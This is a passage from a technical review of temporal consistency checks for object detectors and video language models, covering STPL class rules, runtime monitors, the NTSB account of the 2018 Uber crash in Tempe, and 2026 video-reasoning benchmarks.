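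$$\Box\,\forall Id_1@x.\Big(\big(C(Id_1)=0 \Rightarrow \psi_1\big) \wedge \big(C(Id_1)>0 \Rightarrow \psi_2\big)\Big)$$

with the two parts

$$\psi_1 = \Diamond\Big(\tau - x \le 1 \,\wedge\, \mathcal{F} - x \ge 1 \,\wedge\, \Box\,\exists Id_2.\big(Id_1 = Id_2 \wedge C(Id_2) > 0\big)\Big)$$

$$\psi_2 = \Box\,\forall Id_3.\Big(\big(\mathcal{F} - x \ge 1 \wedge Id_3 = Id_1\big) \Rightarrow C(Id_1) = C(Id_3)\Big)$$

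| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | In this frame and every later one |
| ◇ | In this frame or at least one later one |
| ∀Id₁@x | For every object in the frame; call the object Id₁ and store the frame as x |
| ∀Id₃ | For every object in the frame; call it Id₃ |
| ∃Id₂ | The frame contains an object, Id₂, for which the following is true |
| C(Id) | The object's class, or 0 if it has none; for Id₁, the class in frame x |
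| τ − x | Seconds since frame x |
| 𝓕 − x | Number of frames since frame x |
| ∧ | And |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be too |

The first line therefore means that, for every object in every frame, ψ₁ must hold if the object has no class and ψ₂ must hold if it has one. ψ₁ requires the object to get a class within one second and to have one in every frame from then on. ψ₂ requires the object to have the same class as in frame x whenever it appears in a later frame.

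Read literally, ψ₁ is stricter than the rule stated in words. It requires an object that starts without a class to be present in every later frame, so the formula is false even when the object has actually left the view. ψ₂ doesn't have this problem because it applies only to frames that contain the object.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the formula to six frames from the KITTI driving videos, at 25 frames per second. The table shows the detector's output for object 2.

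| Frame | Time | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 s | Cyclist | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.04 s | Cyclist | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 s | Pedestrian | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.12 s | Cyclist | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.16 s | Pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 s | Cyclist | 0.62 |

Let x be frame 0. The object already has a class, so ψ₂ applies. The object keeps that class in frame 1 but not in frame 2, so the output violates the rule after 0.08 seconds.

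The researchers note that some of the objects' numbers are wrong, and comparing the boxes can help locate these errors. Object 2's boxes in frames 1 and 2 have an IoU of 0.76, so the first change looks like a real class error. In frame 4, its box matches object 3's previous box much better than its own previous box (0.82 against 0.43), so the second change is probably an identity error. The formula is false in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

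If the rule is too strict, an engineer can relax it to require the right class in at least four of every five frames. Object 2 fails this version too, since it is labeled a cyclist in only three of the first five frames. Without the probable identity error in frame 4, it would pass with four out of five. At 30 frames per second, however, the relaxed rule allows the class to be wrong in up to six frames every second.

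### The cost of checking a formula

Checking STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast for all of them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a simpler group of formulas, including the class rule, in which no stored frame or object is used inside the scope of another stored frame. Without the spatial operators, the time to check such a formula grows at most in proportion to

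$$n^k \cdot v \cdot |\varphi| \cdot N^2$$

In this bound, n is the largest number of objects in a frame, k is the number of object variables in use at once, v is the number of stored times, |φ| is the length of the formula, and N is the number of frames. The class rule compares two objects at a time, so k is 2. Doubling either the number of objects or the length of the recording could quadruple the time the check takes.

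### Checking rules live

The STPL program checks finished recordings. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that checks rules in a closely related logic while the camera runs. The tool stores only as many frames as the rule needs. If a rule refers to later frames, the tool must wait for them before giving a result. An engineer can avoid this wait by writing the class rule to compare each object's class with its class in the previous frame.

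One of PerceMon's example rules requires any object detected with confidence above 0.8, and not near the edge of the picture, to have been in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents false alarms when objects enter or leave the view. Because the rule checks only objects in the current frame, it fires when a lost object returns, but never fires if the detector loses a pedestrian permanently. A second rule requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%.

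Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in a driving simulator. With an average of ten objects, each rule took less than 0.7 milliseconds per frame, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second. But the time rose about 30-fold from five objects to ten, so the rules could be too slow for crowded scenes. They didn't report how many errors the rules found.

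Consistency scores can also serve as live monitors. Varghese and colleagues suggested running one such score, the warped mIoU, in cars. An engineer can turn it into a monitor by setting a minimum score. This monitor needs no separate rule for each kind of error, but a low score doesn't identify the object responsible.

Two methods from May 2026 don't rely directly on a detector's labels. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate from images how close each basic condition in a rule is to failing. It then uses separate examples to calculate how wrong the estimates could be, which gives the monitor a statistical guarantee. A single calibration covers every rule built from those conditions. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*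 (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines rules by similarity between a network's internal features, for example how closely the current view resembles a situation the robot should avoid. Both methods mainly check whether a robot or car is behaving safely, so they don't replace rules that require labels to stay steady.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed what the system had computed. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

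| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
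| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The first detection came from radar and all the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so this is not an example of a camera model flickering. "Other" meant an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary.

Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history, so it could use her movement to predict a path only when the classification stayed the same for long enough. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

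Uber's automated driving system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded a warning and began a plan to slow down gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The first violation of the STPL class rule comes at 5.2 seconds, when "vehicle" changes to "other". This is true whether "other" counts as a class or means that the object has no class, because in the second case the object has lost the class it had. A more lenient rule that ignored "other" and compared only the named classes would first be violated at 2.6 seconds, when the class changes to "bicycle".

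These times assume that the radar and lidar detections count as one object, but the system treated the object as new at 5.2 seconds. If we start from the lidar detection instead, the first violation comes at 4.2 seconds if "other" is a class and at about 3.8 seconds if it isn't. A live monitor would therefore need to recognize an object as the same one without relying on its class.

Even the latest of these times would have left room to stop. Based on the speeds and distances the NTSB reports, the car was nearly 50 meters from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 42 meters within the system's own braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, it had little more than 20 meters left. This doesn't show that a monitor would have prevented the crash, because the car would also have had to brake hard when the label changed. A car that always did so might brake often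 for no reason.

Inconsistent labels were only one of several failures. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

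Uber had turned off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Keeping the history makes path prediction less dependent on steady labels, so it can help even when the classifier keeps changing an object's class.

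### False alarms

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on video. A monitor that fires wrongly on one frame in 10,000 will produce about 11 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second.

One remedy is to write the legitimate causes of a change into the rule. Under another STPL rule, if a high-confidence object disappears away from the edges of the picture, another object's box must overlap the missing object's, as it would if something had moved in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to check KITTI's human annotations for objects marked as largely occluded, and found inconsistent labels in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames.

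The exception works only if the model detects the object in front. If a pedestrian walks behind a pillar and the model has no class for pillars, the rule fires even though the pedestrian is correctly missing from its detections.

### Errors that don't change

Rules about change can't find errors that stay the same in every frame. A van that the model always labels as a car satisfies the class rule, and a pedestrian the detector never finds satisfies every rule about flicker. Comparing two sensors can reveal some of these errors. One of Kang and colleagues' assertions fires when a lidar detection has no matching camera detection, and 98% of the cases they checked were real errors. But this assertion can't find an object that both sensors miss.

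Another approach uses the detector's internal activations. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to predict from a lidar detector's activations whether the detector has missed a road user in the area ahead. Their best version uses four frames covering 1.5 seconds. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed road user, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one. A version that used one frame flagged 81.8% of them.

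About 15% of the test frames contained a missed object, so at that setting only about 18% of the alarms would be correct. If the monitor has to catch only half of the frames with missed objects, it fires on 23.9% of the other frames, and about 27% of its alarms are correct. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a standalone safety system.

### What to do when a rule fires

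The right threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, M the harm from ignoring a real error, and F the harm from responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F$$

If ignoring a real error is 20 times as harmful as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow down whenever p is above about 5%. Emergency braking has a higher F, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, so it needs stronger evidence. So a monitor with many false alarms could still be useful for triggering mild responses, such as slowing slightly or running a second detector.

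Kang and colleagues suggest logging the error or triggering a correction, which could be as drastic as shutting down an autopilot. Logging leaves the model's output unchanged, so it can't make that output worse, but it helps only later versions of the model.

When a detection flickers briefly, the software can keep the missing object in the output. Taherin and colleagues' system does this only for objects it has already confirmed. While the detector keeps missing such an object, the system's uncertainty about it grows, which forces the detector to run again. The system removes the object after a set number of consecutive misses, so an object that has really left doesn't stay in the output for long. A new match resets the count.

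Correcting a tracker that has a memory is riskier, because a wrong correction enters the memory and affects later frames. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGIL, a system that monitors SAM 3. Because of this risk, VIGIL collects evidence over several frames before it intervenes. The evidence includes the tracker's confidence and how much the tracked object still looks like the original target. VIGIL also tests the tracker backward by segmenting the first frame from the current memory alone and comparing the result with the user's mask. A tracker that has switched to another object may do badly on this test even if its confidence is high.

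VIGIL combines these signals into a discrepancy score s. For successive frames, the evidence A grows as

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \max(0,\, s_t - \kappa)$$

where κ is the amount of discrepancy that VIGIL ignores. Suppose κ is 0.3 and VIGIL needs evidence of 1. A single frame with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.6, which isn't enough. A score of 0.5 adds 0.2 per frame and reaches the limit after five frames. VIGIL also requires that the mask's area has changed sharply and that the tracker's state still looks unreliable.

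A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters then inspects the track. It can zoom in on part of the frame before deciding whether to keep the mask, erase it or restart the tracker from a new box. VIGIL applies a correction only if the model is confident that the track is wrong.

On the SA-V videos, VIGIL's detector found 86% of lasting failures with about half as many inspections as Dual-Agent, an earlier system that also uses a vision-language model to correct tracks. Bundele and colleagues report that VIGIL improved SAM 3 on all four of their benchmarks and ran 3.3 times as fast as Dual-Agent. But each inspection also uses later frames, so on a live camera the correction would have to wait for them.

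## Consistency in video language models

Rules about vanishing boxes or changing classes need structured outputs, but a video language model answers in words. It takes frames from a video and a written question, such as "When does the woman open the fridge?" It usually gives one answer for the whole video, so researchers can't compare its outputs on neighboring frames. Instead, they ask several related questions and check whether the answers agree with each other and with when the event occurs. If a model replies "from 5 to 12 seconds" and then denies that the woman opens the fridge between 5 and 12 seconds, at least one of its answers is wrong.

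### Asking a model to check its own answer

Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, tested ten models for such contradictions. They sampled 500 videos each from Charades-STA (household activities, about 30 seconds per video) and ActivityNet-Captions (about two minutes per video). After they removed very short events and events that fill more than 70% of a video, they had 707 event descriptions with known times from Charades-STA and 1,422 from ActivityNet-Captions.

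The model first gives the start and end of the event. The answer counts as correct if its time span has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. An answer of 5 to 12 seconds for an event at 6 to 14 seconds shares 6 of 9 seconds, an IoU of 0.67. For each event that the model locates correctly, four further tests follow:

- The model locates the event again from three rewordings of the description.
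- The researchers move the event's frames to another part of the video, and the model locates the event again.
- The model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the event happens in the time span it gave. Some questions describe a slightly different event, so always answering yes doesn't work.
- The model answers similar questions about parts of the event, such as whether a girl is outdoors.

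The table gives results for five of the models on the Charades videos. The last four columns are percentages of the events that the model had located correctly. A model that guessed would score about 50% in the last two.

| Model | Events located | Reworded | Moved | Whole event checked | Parts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 14.4% | 89.2 | 8.8 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| VTimeLLM | 27.3% | 83.2 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
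| TimeChat | 30.5% | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 74.3 | 32.8 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 85.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 70.8 |

Video-ChatGPT had the highest score of all ten models for reworded descriptions and the lowest for moved events. A model that ignored the scene and gave nearly the same time span for every version of a video would produce this pattern. VideoChat2 and Video-LLaVA came close to doing so. The average IoU between answers before and after the event was moved was 0.77 for VideoChat2 and 0.80 for Video-LLaVA, compared with 0.36 for Gemini.

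Better accuracy didn't necessarily make a model more consistent. After ordinary fine-tuning, TimeChat located 55.8% of events, up from 30.5%, but its score for checking whole events fell from 45.9% to 30.0%. Jung and colleagues then used their VTune method to train it to confirm accurate descriptions and times and to correct false ones. This raised the share of events it located to 76.2% and its checking score to 58.8%.

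Errors in the original time labels make these figures less certain. *TimeLens* (2025) corrected labels from the same two collections. On Charades, the share of events that Gemini 2.5 Pro located rose from 25.5% to 61.1% with the corrected labels, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stayed at about 38%. The old labels may have excluded many correct answers from the consistency tests.

### Attention heads that fail to tell moments apart

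Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability*, looked for the cause of the contradictions inside TimeChat. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, which separately decide how much weight each word gives to each part of the video. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, pay much attention to the video. For each of these, the researchers measured how much of that attention falls on the right moment:

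$$S = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T}\frac{\sum_{k \in V_{\text{event}}} A_{q,k}}{\sum_{k \in V} A_{q,k}}$$

T is the set of words describing the event, V is the set of video pieces, and V_event is the subset of V from the event's true time span. A is the attention that word q gives to piece k. If an event fills 3 of 10 seconds, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.3, and one that attends only to the event scores 1.

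Across the Charades videos, this score had a correlation of 0.48 with consistency, both for reworded descriptions and for moved events. But consistency was measured by multiplying the two answers' IoUs with the true time. A model that gave the same wrong time twice would score zero, so the correlation is partly with accuracy. Event length could also contribute, because a long event receives more attention from a head that spreads its attention evenly, and a vague answer overlaps a long event more.

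The researchers therefore changed the attention directly:

$$A' = (1-\alpha)\,A + \alpha\,A_{\text{event}}$$

A_event spreads attention evenly over the event's true time span, and α sets the strength of the change. Li and colleagues report that mild changes improved the answers for original descriptions, reworded descriptions and moved events. At full strength, the average attention score rose from 0.30 to 0.86, but the answer score for moved events rose only from 45.8% to 47.7%, and the answer scores for original and reworded descriptions fell by about two points each.

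This is evidence that attention in these heads affects the answers, but it is weak evidence for the researchers' stronger claim that poor discrimination between moments is the primary cause of inconsistency. The intervention gave the heads the true time span, which is the answer to the question, yet the model still failed on more than half of the moved events. Other heads or later steps must account for much of the problem.

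Li and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method, temporally conditioned attention sharpening (TCAS). For each selected head and word, it divides the moments of the video into those with above-average attention, P, and those with below-average attention, N. The loss is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; m + \max N - \min P\big)$$

The loss is zero only if every moment in P gets more attention than every moment in N by at least the margin m. Suppose m is 0.2 and a head divides its attention among four moments as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first two in P and the last two in N. The loss is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the attention is instead 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the loss is zero. TCAS doesn't use the event's true time, so sharp attention to the wrong moment also has zero loss. Only the ordinary training loss, which TCAS supplements, favors the right answer.

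The table compares TimeChat with and without TCAS on two sets of training data. The last three columns again cover only events that the model located correctly.

| Training | Events located | Reworded | Moved | Whole event checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 55.8% | 91.3 | 18.9 | 30.0 |
| Standard data with TCAS | 66.2% | 91.3 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| VTune data | 76.2% | 90.8 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
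| VTune data with TCAS | 83.3% | 90.1 | 47.4 | 63.5 |

With standard data, TCAS made TimeChat much more consistent. With VTune data, which already targets consistency, it mainly helped the model locate more events, and the score for moved events didn't change. TCAS also improved two other models, so its benefit isn't specific to TimeChat. But training changes much more than the selected heads' attention, so these gains don't establish the cause either.

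### How models of 2026 do

Newer tests use groups of related questions or questions about the same object over time. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) uses groups of four related questions and squares the share of correct answers in each group. A model that gets two right in every group has an accuracy of 50% but a score of 25%. When the questions form a chain of reasoning, answers after the first mistake don't count. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts 90.7. A high score requires getting every question in a group right, so both ordinary errors and contradictions lower the score.

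*TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow an object as it disappears, returns or changes. Chen and colleagues used SAM 3 to track objects in real videos and generated questions from the tracks. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) points out that many models answer video questions without using the order of the frames. Chen and colleagues therefore removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, from single frames or from shuffled frames. After people checked a sample, 2,323 questions remained.

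GPT-5.5 was the best of 23 models, with 47.1% correct. Humans scored 89.3%, and guessing would score 30.4%. On questions about whether an object disappears or reappears, GPT-5.5 scored 78.4%, slightly above the human score of 75.4%. On counting events, it scored 18.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most models were given only 32 frames per video, or about one per second in a video of average length, so some of the events to be counted may have been missing from those frames.

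The questions about whether a returning object is the same one are less informative. GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% on them, but a much smaller model that saw only one frame scored 87.0%, and another small model scored zero. Nearly all of these questions probably have the same answer. The percentages are also consistent with there being only 23 questions.

The shell game is a stricter test of identity. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups repeatedly, so no later frame shows where the ball is. In March, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) found that every model it tested scored near chance, and that some described swaps that never happened. By November, some models did much better, according to *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the table, "thinking" means the model writes out intermediate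 steps before answering. The 50-swap games use still images of each swap. Guessing scores 33%.

| Model | 5 swaps | 16 swaps | 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking | 84% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on the game | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM, trained on the game | 100% | 91% | 99% |

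Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's fixed number of layers. Each swap changes the result of the previous one, so the model has to process them in order. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and no layers were left after about ten swaps.

Their own model, RecurrentVLM, is the same Qwen model with a feedback loop. Each attention layer uses its own outputs for earlier frames when it processes new ones, so the model can update the ball's position as the video continues. Thinking has a similar effect because the model writes the position down as text. A known drawback of the feedback loop is that the latest state overwrites details of earlier moments.

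### Noticing events that can't happen

Giving consistent answers is a different skill from detecting an inconsistency in the video. Suppose a basket covers a ball on a table, and the table is empty when the basket lifts. If a model says the ball is still there under every wording of the question, its answers are consistent, but it has missed the disappearance. Another model might correctly report that the table is empty but wrongly conclude that nothing impossible happened.

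Hand-written rules treat a vanished object as a likely detector error. In this case the ball is actually missing from the footage, so a correct model should report that it is gone.

In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used such videos to build PriorPair, a set of 828 pairs of short clips, 168 of them for testing. One clip in each pair shows the expected event, and the other shows a similar scene with a different outcome. Some altered clips show something impossible, such as the empty table under the basket, an object vanishing in plain view, or one suddenly appearing on an empty table. Others show something possible but unexpected, such as a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them. For impossible events, the model judges whether the clip is physically valid, and for unexpected ones, whether the expected event occurred.

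A model gets credit only if it judges both clips in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25% and calling every clip normal would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.7% and GPT-4o 31.0%, while the eight open models scored between 1.8% and 22.0%. Gemini and GPT-4o both scored zero on pairs involving objects that vanish or appear, but that category has only nine test pairs, so their true success rate could be as high as about a third. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

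Two open models, InternVL2.5 and VideoLLaMA3, were correct on over 97% of the expected clips but under 15% of the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are based on expectation instead of what the video shows. A bias toward answering yes would produce much the same scores, because "valid" and "occurred" are always the correct answers for the expected clips.

The models' descriptions give more direct evidence. InternVL2.5 described the decisive fact correctly in only 7% of the impossible clips, and still labeled two thirds of those clips valid. For unexpected but possible events, it described the outcome correctly in 37% of clips and almost always classified those clips correctly. Most failures therefore begin with a wrong description. In one example, VideoLLaMA3 correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame, which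 suggests that wrong descriptions don't always come from failing to detect the detail.

*Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) provides stronger evidence that expectations affect models' answers. It tested three small open models on 178 two-option questions about videos that contradict common expectations. Accuracy ranged from 16.3% to 37.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something was biasing the models toward the wrong answer. Doubling the number of frames from 8 to 16 changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. All three models gave the same answer to 65.2% of the questions, and that answer was wrong 85.3% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence of correctness when they share expectations.

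Zhao and colleagues also trained models to describe what they see before explaining and judging it, and put both clips of a pair in the same training step. InternVL2.5's score on PriorPair rose from 13.1% to 45.8%. It judged half of the altered clips correctly, up from 13%, but its accuracy on expected clips fell from 98.8% to 92.3%.

The improvement carried over poorly to IntPhys2, a separate test with computer-generated scenes. InternVL2.5 correctly judged 93.5% of the possible events and 6.9% of the impossible ones before training, and 45.5% and 56.7% after. It had stopped calling almost everything possible, but its overall accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%, so it still couldn't tell possible events from impossible ones.
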